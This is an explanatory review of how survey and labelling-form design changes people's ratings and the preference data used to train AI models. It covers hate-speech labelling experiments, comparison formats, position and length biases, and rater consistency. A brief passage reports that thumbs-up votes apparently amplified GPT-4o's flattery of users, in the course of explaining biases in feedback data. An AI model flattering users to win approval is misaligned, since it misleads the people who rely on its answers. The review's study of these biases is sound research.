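A form can state "This response is helpful" and ask how far the rater agrees, or it can ask directly how helpful the response is, with options from "not at all" to "very". Acquiescent raters, who tend to agree with statements whatever they say, will tend to score the response too highly on the first form. The direct question avoids this, although raters who favour the ends of scales can still score the response too highly. Even wording that seems equivalent can change answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television.

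Surveys can detect acquiescence by including statements that contradict each other. Buskirk and colleagues asked people whether they preferred to work with an insurance agent and whether they preferred to deal with the company directly. Anyone who agreed with both was probably agreeing out of habit or had not read carefully, but the researchers did not report how many people did this. A phone survey doesn't have to use agree/disagree questions, but they are common in grids because every statement can share the same options. A grid of statements on a computer can therefore encourage both acquiescence and straightlining.

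The number of options affects how finely people can express a judgement. At the end of their survey, Buskirk and colleagues asked people to rate their overall satisfaction with the insurer again, switching them from buttons to a slider or vice versa. On the 5-point scale, 80% gave exactly the same answer, compared with 56% on the 11-point scale. An exact match is more likely by chance when there are fewer options, so this doesn't show that the 5-point scale measures satisfaction better. On the 11-point scale, 89% came within one point of their earlier answer, and one point on that scale is a much smaller change than one point on the 5-point scale.

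A shorter scale may also make extreme responding harder to recognise. Someone with a fairly strong opinion may have to choose the end of a 5-point scale, but could choose 8 or 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Eleven buttons are hard to fit across a phone screen, which puts some pressure on designers to use shorter scales. Giving phone users a slider or a vertical list would solve the space problem but introduce another difference from the computer version. A format that works well on one device may also work less well on another. Buskirk and colleagues cite earlier work by Toepoel and Funke in which the gap between sliders and buttons appeared with 5 and 7 points on computers but with 11 points on mobile devices.

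Without a "don't know" option, people who have no opinion must skip the question or choose an answer anyway, such as the midpoint or whatever seems agreeable. But offering the option can encourage satisficing, because people who could form an opinion with a little effort may choose "don't know" instead. Toepoel and Funke found no significant variation in the total number of "not applicable" answers, which suggests that neither phones nor sliders made people much more likely to choose that kind of answer. A phone screen has room for the option, but in a long list it may be out of view.

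In preference labelling, "I can't tell" means something different from a tie. A rater who understands two answers to a medical question may judge them equally good, while another may have no idea which is correct. If the form offers only a tie, both raters will click it, and the developer will conclude that the answers are equally good when one of them may be dangerously wrong. A form with only two buttons, one for each answer, forces both raters to guess.

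Some questions ask people to tick everything that applies, such as all the problems with a response. An unticked box can mean either "no" or "I didn't consider it", and people who stop after one or two ticks will leave problems unmarked. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each problem forces people to consider them all, so they would report more of the real problems, but people who tend to agree would also say yes to problems that aren't there. Either format can be used on a phone, though separate questions take up more screens and a long checklist requires scrolling.

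### Labelling hate speech on one screen or two

In *Improving labeling through social science insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested whether such design choices affect how people label training data. Raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Some answered both questions on one screen, while others answered them on two successive screens, in either order.

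In a study by Kern and colleagues, raters who saw both questions on a single screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. When the questions were on two screens, the shares were 46.6% and 35.4% with hate speech first, and 39.3% and 33.8% with offensive language first. Raters were about 7 percentage points more likely to label a tweet as hate speech if that question came first. They may have used the first question to record that a tweet was nasty and then felt less need to say so again. But offensive labels were slightly less common when that question came first, which does not fit Kern and colleagues' description of the order effect as working in both directions.

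The raters judged something in front of them, as people do when they compare AI responses, so the study is closer to preference labelling than a survey about car insurance is. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the labels would behave differently.

### Five screen designs and the models trained on them

Kern and colleagues studied how screen design affects labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research, to label 3,000 tweets. Every rater first read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs and up to 50 tweets. Three raters labelled each tweet in each design, which produced 44,900 sets of labels after some corrupted records were dropped.

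One design showed both labels and a "neither" option on a single screen, and raters could select one or both labels. In two designs, raters answered two questions about each tweet on successive screens, and the designs differed only in which question came first. In the remaining two, raters answered one question for all their tweets and then answered the other question for the same tweets.

| Screen design | Tweets labelled offensive | Tweets labelled hate speech | Model's balanced accuracy, offensive language | Model's balanced accuracy, hate speech |
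|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

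The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters may have settled for one label when both applied. Seeing the labels together may also have made raters think too hard about the difference between them. Another possibility is that button order mattered, since hate speech always came first. The researchers say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed. They suspect the single screen is the most common design in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

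In both experiments, using a single screen changed the labels, but it produced the largest number of "offensive" labels in 2022 and the smallest in 2023. A developer therefore can't apply a correction from one project to another.

Raters applied the hate-speech label more often when the form put more separation between that question and the one about offensive language. The label's share was about 27% with both questions on one screen, 28% to 30% with them on successive screens, and 32% to 34% when raters answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Perhaps raters who have just thought about offensive language, or are about to, reserve "hate speech" for worse tweets. If so, asking raters whether an AI response is helpful could change what they count as accurate on the same form, but raters in this study did not judge AI responses.

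Question order also mattered, most clearly when raters went through all their tweets twice. The share of offensive labels fell from 59.0% when the question about offensive language came first to 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue affected the second round. They also report a significant order effect on hate speech labels when the questions alternated, but this is weaker evidence because the difference was only 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 1.3 points even if every label were independent, and labels from the same rater are not.

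The researchers also took the majority label for each tweet in each design and measured how well the designs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For offensive language, agreement between the single screen and each of the other designs was between 0.63 and 0.66, while agreement among the other designs was between 0.70 and 0.74. For hate speech, all the scores were between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical screens, because each majority came from only three people. The researchers did not run any design twice, so we can't tell how much.

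The researchers trained a separate version of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the labels from each of the five designs. They used 2,250 of the tweets for training and tested each version on the labels from all five designs for the other 750. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results to reduce the influence of chance in training.

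Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of offensive tweets that the model flags and the share of inoffensive tweets that it does not flag. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5. On offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772 and the one trained on labels from the best design scored 0.802, so changing the screen raised the score by up to 3 percentage points. On hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704, and at least one other design scored lower than the single screen.

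Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language on every design's test labels, including those from their own design. Their poor performance was therefore not simply because four-fifths of the test labels came from the designs that separated the questions. Models generally did no better on labels from the design they had learned from than on labels from other designs. The scores measure only agreement with raters, because nobody had an independent record of which tweets were truly offensive.

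The models' predictions are better evidence that the screen design affected them. When predicting offensive language, models trained on the four separated designs scored 0.86 to 0.90 with one another on the same agreement scale, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the model trained on the single-screen design. Training will have averaged out many random differences between raters, but the difference between one screen and two remained. A consistent bias in preference labels could affect a reward model in the same way.

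It is unclear how much this would matter for a reward model. A reward model's main task is to rank responses, and annotators can call more tweets offensive overall without changing their view of which tweets are worse. Kern and colleagues also measured the chance that a model scores a tweet labelled offensive higher than one labelled inoffensive, which is closer to ranking. This ranged from 84.6% for the single screen to 86.6% for the best design, a smaller gap than in balanced accuracy. For hate speech, it ranged from 79.4% to 80.6%, and the single screen did best.

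The study has other limits as evidence about preference judgements. BERT is tiny compared with current language models, and the training set for each version was small. The researchers deliberately included many tweets on which earlier raters had disagreed, and people are probably more sensitive to screen design when a case is difficult. All the tweets were in English, and all the raters lived in the United States. A different group of about 180 people used each design, so some of the difference between models could come from the people, despite random assignment. Training each model ten times does not remove that uncertainty. The study did not compare phones with computers.

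### Long sessions and pre-filled answers

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested Kern and colleagues' suspicion about fatigue. According to Beck's summary in *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), raters became slightly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. They may have been tired, but they may also have grown used to the language and found later tweets less shocking.

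The previous item can also affect a rating. A mildly rude tweet might seem harmless after a vicious one, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. Or the rater might carry over the earlier judgement and mark both as offensive, which researchers call assimilation. If every rater sees the tweets in the same order, these effects will make the same tweets look better or worse every time.

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) still use the 2023 experiment to show that screen design affects models, and they cite no replication of it. They also describe a newer experiment on forms that already contain an answer from an AI system. Raters saw a company's table of carbon dioxide emissions and a figure supposedly from an AI system, and had to say whether the figure was correct. In the example on the slides,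 the AI figure is 523 but the table shows 533.

Beck reports that raters were less likely to correct the AI's figure when they had to enter the right one after marking it wrong. This resembles motivated misreporting in surveys, where "no" is usually the answer that saves work, but here it was "yes", which gave raters a reason to agree. Apparent acquiescence can therefore come from the design of the form as well as from the rater.

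The experiment used a task with correct answers and did not test preference labels. But if a labelling form asks for a written reason or an improved response after each criticism, people may be more tempted to withhold criticism on a phone, where writing takes more effort. The device would then affect their judgements even if they could read and understand the responses equally well on both screens. An experiment could check this by randomly assigning both the device and whether the form asks for an explanation.

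## How does the comparison screen change which AI response is preferred?

Rating a car insurer or labelling a tweet only loosely resembles the judgements that train AI systems. In all but one of the studies below, people judged AI outputs such as written answers, spoken answers and computer code. In the other, they judged the routes of a vehicle in a simple game. The researchers varied the answer format, the wording of the question, the order of the responses, or whether people read or listened. None of these experiments assigned people to a phone or a computer, so any implications for devices are inferred.

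### Scoring responses or comparing them

If raters had settled preferences, comparing two responses directly and scoring each one separately would usually produce the same winner.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of judging responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Raters scored single responses from 1 to 7. Separately, they saw pairs of responses and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s made a tie, and checked these against 500 direct comparisons. The two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

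The format probably has less effect than this suggests. In 45.0% of the comparisons, the two methods disagreed only mildly, with one producing a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in 14.2%. Raters also disagreed with one another when they used the same format. One rater's comparisons matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By the same count, scores and comparisons matched about 63% of the time. Chance alone would give roughly 55% in both cases, so raters seem to have found these pairs hard to tell apart in either format.

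The format may still have changed what raters paid attention to. In one example, raters who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Raters who scored the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. The raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and compared the pairs at a different time, with the items in a new order. Because the same people did both tasks, differences between people could not explain a mismatch. A rater's scores and comparisons gave the same result for 60% of pairs and opposite winners for 12%.

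Some of that mismatch would have occurred even if the format hadn't changed, because people don't always repeat their own judgements. The raters never did the same task twice, so the experiment can't separate this inconsistency from the effect of the format. For reference, two raters who both compared the responses directly agreed on 59% of pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs causing strong disagreement between raters were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of about 25%. They conclude that the difficulty of a judgement depends more on the design of the task than on the responses. However, only two people judged each pair, so a single careless answer could make a pair look controversial in one format and not in the other. The data better supports the conclusion that comparisons are no more reliable than scores, because agreement between raters was similar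 in both formats. Developers often choose comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable.

### Scales for the strength of a preference

Scores and comparisons agreed much better in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Raters scored two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or said that neither response was valid. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

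The correlation is high partly because raters scored and compared the responses in one sitting, with both in front of them. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to say the second is better. The researchers also had three to five people judge most pairs, averaged the three most similar answers, and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those answers were far apart. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that scores and comparisons would agree if developers collected them separately, with one rater for each.

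When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still leaned towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. Direct comparisons therefore pick up some small differences that the separate scores miss.

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences, but the average preference still rounded to zero for 22% of pairs because raters had leaned in opposite directions. Leaving out the tie option seems to have turned some raters' indecision into disagreement between raters. The researchers could see this disagreement and exclude those pairs from training, whereas a developer with only one rater per pair would have recorded a preference for every one of those pairs.

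Developers often discard the strength of a preference, but it can be useful. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. A model trained only on which response raters preferred scored 91.5%. When "much better" counted three times as much in training as "slightly better", the score rose to 92.7%. A model trained on the separate helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, so neither preferences nor helpfulness scores had a clear advantage when both covered the same responses. Training on both scored slightly higher, at 93.7%.

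Giving strong preferences more weight also brings back the problem of extreme responding. If one rater says "much better" where others would say "better", her label counts for 3 instead of 2. Averaging several raters' labels would reduce the problem, though Wang and colleagues did not test how much response styles affected their models.

Sliders record the strength of a preference more finely, but the same gap between two ratings can mean different things depending on the setting. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned Americans recruited through Prolific to read AI responses or hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. The 94 people who passed an attention check rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100 that did not show the number, then said which of each pair they preferred. When they preferred one response, their two ratings differed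 by a median of 34 points among readers and 20 among listeners.

Treating any gap below 25 points as a tie would erase more than half of listeners' stated preferences, but fewer than half of readers'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off separately for text and audio, or keeping the ratings as numbers. A single cut-off would carry the same risk if phone and computer users spread their slider answers differently, but this experiment did not compare those devices.

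Whether people score or compare responses can also change which trained model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a prompt. When human raters compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When raters scored the responses instead, the two reward models produced similar gains of about 5 and 4 percentage points.

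### Changing how people choose in a driving game

A labelling form may also influence what raters take "better" to mean. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid towards a marker. Each move loses 1 point, a coin gains 1 point and reaching the marker gains 50. Raters learned the rules by controlling the vehicle themselves, then chose between two short paths from the same starting square. Everyone had learned the same point values, so the researchers could study how people turn those values into a choice.

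There is more than one sensible way to compare the two paths. Suppose each lasts three moves. One picks up a coin but leads directly away from the marker, for a total of −2 points. The other heads straight for the marker without reaching it yet, for a total of −3. The coin path has more points so far, but it leaves the vehicle six squares further from the marker, so the vehicle will finish 5 points lower overall.

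Raters who count only the points earned in the clip are using partial return, while those who judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible driving are using regret. To infer what people value from their choices, a training algorithm has to assume one of these rules, and most assume partial return. If a rater used regret and chose the direct path, an algorithm that assumes partial return would treat her choice as evidence that coins have zero or negative value.

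Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm assumes, rather than changing the algorithm to suit people. In one experiment, the screen displayed either the partial return or the regret of each path. The instructions did not tell raters to use these numbers, but their choices moved clearly towards whichever rule the numbers reflected. In practice, a developer could not display these numbers, because calculating them requires the values that the developer is trying to learn from the labels.

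A second experiment taught raters to calculate partial return or regret and gave them practice with feedback. This also moved their choices clearly towards the rule they had learned, though the form's question changed to match the rule, so the training may not explain the whole shift. Other raters received the same training and then judged a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Those who had learned partial return still used it more than the control group did, but training in regret made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired those raters, who did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices were also already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

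The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage preferences based on partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage preferences based on regret. The question about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect. The question about decisions moved people slightly in the intended direction, but the difference could have been due to chance.

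To see whether wording matters more when outcomes are uncertain, the researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place. In this version, regret differs from a rule based on how much a path improves the expected final score. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use the expected-score rule. The question had no significant effect on their use of that rule, but it significantly increased their use of regret.

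| What changed | Intended rule | Raters (changed form / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the labels train a better driver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
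| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with random tunnels | Expected score | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last column shows whether an algorithm that assumed the intended rule learned to drive near-perfectly more often from these labels than from the control group's labels. It usually did. In the one case where it did worse, the researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering values from partial return.

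Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, who each gave about 50 labels. The statistical tests compared individual labels, so one or two unusual raters could have strongly influenced a result. The evidence is strongest for displaying numbers, where the groups were about four times as large.

These results may not carry over to text. Partial return and regret can rank two paths differently because each path is a series of decisions with consequences still to come. When people compare complete responses to a single prompt, the distinction largely disappears. Raters of text also have no agreed points system, so researchers can't calculate which choice follows from the raters' values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks, where an early step may look bad but lead to a good result.

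The words and numbers on a form affect how people choose, and this might carry over to comparisons of AI responses. For example, if a form showed an automatic quality score beside each response, raters might be more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. Telling raters what their answers are for could also affect their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were teaching an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it what they thought was right.

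### Which response comes first

The order of responses can affect which one people prefer if they don't read both equally carefully. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, describes one programmer who read the first suggestion closely and skimmed the others. Another believed that the software had ranked the suggestions and that the top one must be the closest to what the programmer wanted.

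In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from programmers while they worked. Their software shows two AI suggestions in a code editor, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the software counts each acceptance as a vote. In early trials, people were confused when the two suggestions looked different on the screen, so the designers gave both the same appearance.

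Accepting the top suggestion takes one key instead of two, so programmers in a hurry may choose it more often. Chi and colleagues therefore randomised which AI model appeared on top. This prevents the position from favouring any model on average, but if many programmers always accepted the top suggestion, good and bad models would still look more alike than they are.

The median programmer took 7 seconds to vote, which Chi and colleagues interpret as a sign that people considered both suggestions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later reused the data but kept only the votes for the second suggestion, because people might have accepted the first without really looking at the other. This also excludes everyone who compared the two carefully and preferred the first.

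In the NVIDIA data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but this difference alone does not establish a position effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have left a fresher impression, or that stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness scores also favoured the second response by a similar amount, but raters gave those scores while looking at the same pair, so position could have affected them too.

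Dsouza and Kovatchev had a better way to check whether position affects preference, because raters also scored each response alone. In the paired comparisons, raters preferred the first response in 43% of pairs and the second in 37%. The responses shown first in pairs also scored higher alone, with 23% getting the top score compared with 16% of those shown second. Position in a pair can't affect the score of a response shown alone, so the first responses were probably better.

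The clearest evidence of a position effect comes from the experiment with readers and listeners, which balanced the order of the responses. People read or heard two responses in turn and rated the second an estimated 2.6 points higher on the 100-point slider. Broukhim and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between text and audio. Readers who named a winner had usually rated the two responses much more than 2.6 points apart, so the order would mainly matter for close pairs.

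This finding may be relevant to phones, because two long responses rarely fit side by side on a small screen and a designer will probably stack them or show them one after the other. Broukhim and colleagues note that developers often put text responses side by side to reduce order effects. However, their experiment did not include a side-by-side version, and none of the studies above randomly assigned people to different layouts, so how much stacking changes the choice between two AI responses is still unknown.

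### Length, reading and listening

Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected, but Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses received higher ratings. This may be because Bansal and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, while Broukhim and colleagues chose a quarter of their pairs for having very different lengths.

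The link between length and ratings was about 40% stronger for people who read the responses than for people who heard the same words. Longer responses may contain more useful information, but that can't explain the difference between the two groups. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker for listeners because they can't skim a response or see how long it is. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it needs confirmation.

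If raters like long responses partly because they look long, a small screen could reduce that appeal by showing only the opening lines, even for raters who don't mind scrolling. Or raters might scroll past most of the text and still be impressed by its length. None of these studies measured scrolling, so they can't show which happens.

On a small screen, raters might also give more weight to how a response begins, since they may see only the first paragraph before scrolling. This is speculation, but Lambert lists the undue influence of a response's opening among the biases that can enter preference data. He also lists preferences for long responses and certain kinds of formatting, which he says are easier to detect and correct than subtler biases such as a liking for flattery.

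Going back to the first response takes effort in any format that presents one response at a time. In the audio group, people replayed the first response after hearing the second in only 23% of trials. In the other trials, they relied on memory or on the rating they had already given. A rater on a phone who has scrolled down to the second response faces a somewhat similar problem, although scrolling back is quicker than listening again.

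Readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Only about nine people rated each response, so some of this disagreement must be noise, and the two groups agreed more often when the ratings were further apart. Neither reading nor listening favoured one kind of response overall. The preferred response changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with an earlier message, compared with 35% of those that made sense alone.

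These figures are direct evidence that the way people receive a response can change which one they prefer, even when the words are identical. They do not measure the effect of device, because moving from text to speech is a much bigger change than moving from a computer to a phone.

### Votes inside working products

Companies and public bodies also collect preferences from people who are using an AI system for their own purposes and aren't paid to examine its outputs carefully. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked which they prefer. Lambert reproduces an example where the two responses were so similar in content that the vote would have provided little information. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures, and the companies train their models on users' selections.

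The French government runs a public website called compar:IA, where visitors enter a prompt and see responses from two AI models side by side. They can react to individual messages or vote for one model over a whole conversation. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so people can't simply choose a brand they like. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Anyone can vote without an account, which makes taking part easy but means the researchers know little about the voters. Schools and universities use the site widely, so students may account for a large share of the votes.

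People who vote may also differ from users of the same product who do not. Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 programmers while offering more than 4.5 million suggestions, about one vote for every 390. Programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they waited longer, so speed affected which comparisons produced a vote. The software showed the two suggestions only once both were ready, so that speed would not also affect which one programmers chose.

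Lambert points out that people may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly, now that many models spend time reasoning first. A site that displayed each response as soon as it was ready could therefore help or hurt the faster model, depending on what users expected.

Votes in a product can also produce a different ranking of models from votes on a general comparison website. Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of ten models from the editor with rankings from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, where 1 would mean identical order. The editor shows suggestions differently from a chat page, but its users and tasks are also different, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone.

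The simplest feedback in a chat product is a thumbs up or thumbs down. It records even less than a score from 1 to 5, because a thumbs up can mean that a response was excellent or merely acceptable. It also doesn't record the user's reason, so a thumbs down may mean that an answer was false or that it was true but unwelcome. No vote could mean that the response was fine, that it was mediocre, or that the user never noticed the buttons.

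The person voting is usually the one who wrote the prompt. She knows what she wanted, but she may also enjoy being told that she is right. Lambert describes it as an open question whether someone else should judge the responses, to avoid rewarding flattery. There is a little evidence that outsiders can give similar scores. In an experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers' ratings were within half a point, on average, of those given by the people who had held the conversations. But the researchers chose harmless topics, on which people may have had little reason to want flattery.

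OpenAI thinks thumbs votes probably amplified GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Each vote rated a single answer, so it did not compare a flattering answer with a more honest one. A user who clicked thumbs up might have preferred the more honest answer if she had seen both side by side, or she might still have preferred the flattery. Thumbs votes alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a developer could test them by randomly showing some users a single response with thumbs buttons and others the same response beside a more honest one.

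## How consistent are raters with themselves?

To measure how often raters change their answers within a single format, researchers need to show them the same item in that format more than once. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not do this in their experiment, and few studies of AI preferences have.

Researchers measure whether raters agree with each other more often than whether they agree with themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben compare two answers, and Ana chooses the blunt one while Ben chooses the gentle one. They may have different tastes, or both may have picked more or less at random. Recruiting more raters won't show which, because two camps of 50 people with firm opinions produce about the same split as 100 people who are guessing. It helps more to ask Ana and Ben again a week later. If raters who disagree like this usually repeat their choices, they probably do have different tastes, but if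 they often switch, much of the disagreement is chance.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were. Agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when they saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people. Preferences may be less stable than these judgements of similarity.

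A rater can be consistent and still give bad labels. One who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat her answers, and so will one who always chooses the answer on the left, if the layout doesn't change. In many datasets, nobody can check consistency by matching a rater's first answer with her second because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets do not reliably identify raters.

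### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types and argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from Converse's 1964 research on public opinion. He found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should exclude such answers or give them less weight.

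A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It can change with the wording. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. But a constructed preference still carries some information. A rater who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable.

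A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale, and is addressed by fixing the form or screening the raters. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, and usually stays the same over time and when the wording changes. The types are hard to tell apart in practice, because someone with no opinion and someone with a very changeable one can give identical ratings.

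### Similar items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people wrote their own prompts and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters scored 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). These raters judged requests to an AI system, not its responses, so their scores are not preference labels in the usual sense.

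Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to prompts with similar meanings. To find these prompts, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

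The researchers chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. But if the shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them would be larger than one standard deviation, whatever their cause. The share of shifts above 15 points is therefore not enough by itself to show that people are unusually inconsistent.

In 44 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and AI model were identical, but the two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these cases by looking at the content and the scores.

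| Type of answer | Cases | Example of a response | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that just repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

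Forty-four cases are very few for a dataset with more than 68,000 rated responses. The cases also can't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected only those where the scores differed. The researchers do not report how many identical items received similar scores, so readers cannot calculate how often people contradicted themselves on exact repeats.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they called an answer a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a reasonable preference that would explain it. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in this category, but that follows largely from the method. PRISM showed up to four responses to an opening prompt, so a rater might have scored the same greeting lower when a warmer one appeared beside it.

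In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have seen the two identical responses together rather than on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses that the same model had generated separately for the same prompt, and these could be identical. One of the 44 was a reply offering more help with investing, which a model is unlikely to have repeated word for word in another conversation. If the duplicates appeared together, a rater may have scored them differently because the form seemed to require different scores, which would be an effect of the interface rather than a change of mind.

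The slider may also make scores less consistent. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous scale is demanding to use and makes a person's scores noisier. They recommend treating scores within about 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, based partly on how the same participants rated duplicate responses. Imprecise use of the slider could explain many small differences, though probably not a jump from 10 to 100.

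### Do the inconsistency rates add up?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the rate of 19.9% for all 683 pairs together. The 56.4% almost certainly comes from a much larger pool described in the paper's appendix, which has 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The appendix refers to 1,396 raters with enough data to test, and 683 pairs can't cover that many people. This makes it a better explanation than a few very consistent raters having supplied most of the 683 pairs.

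Most of the larger pool probably consists of different responses to the same prompt. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs in which one person rated two models' responses to the same opening prompt, which is close to the size of the pool. A rater who scores a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is using the scale correctly, so the 56.4% is poor evidence that the typical rater is inconsistent. Even the 19.9% may be too high, because more than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved non-identical responses.

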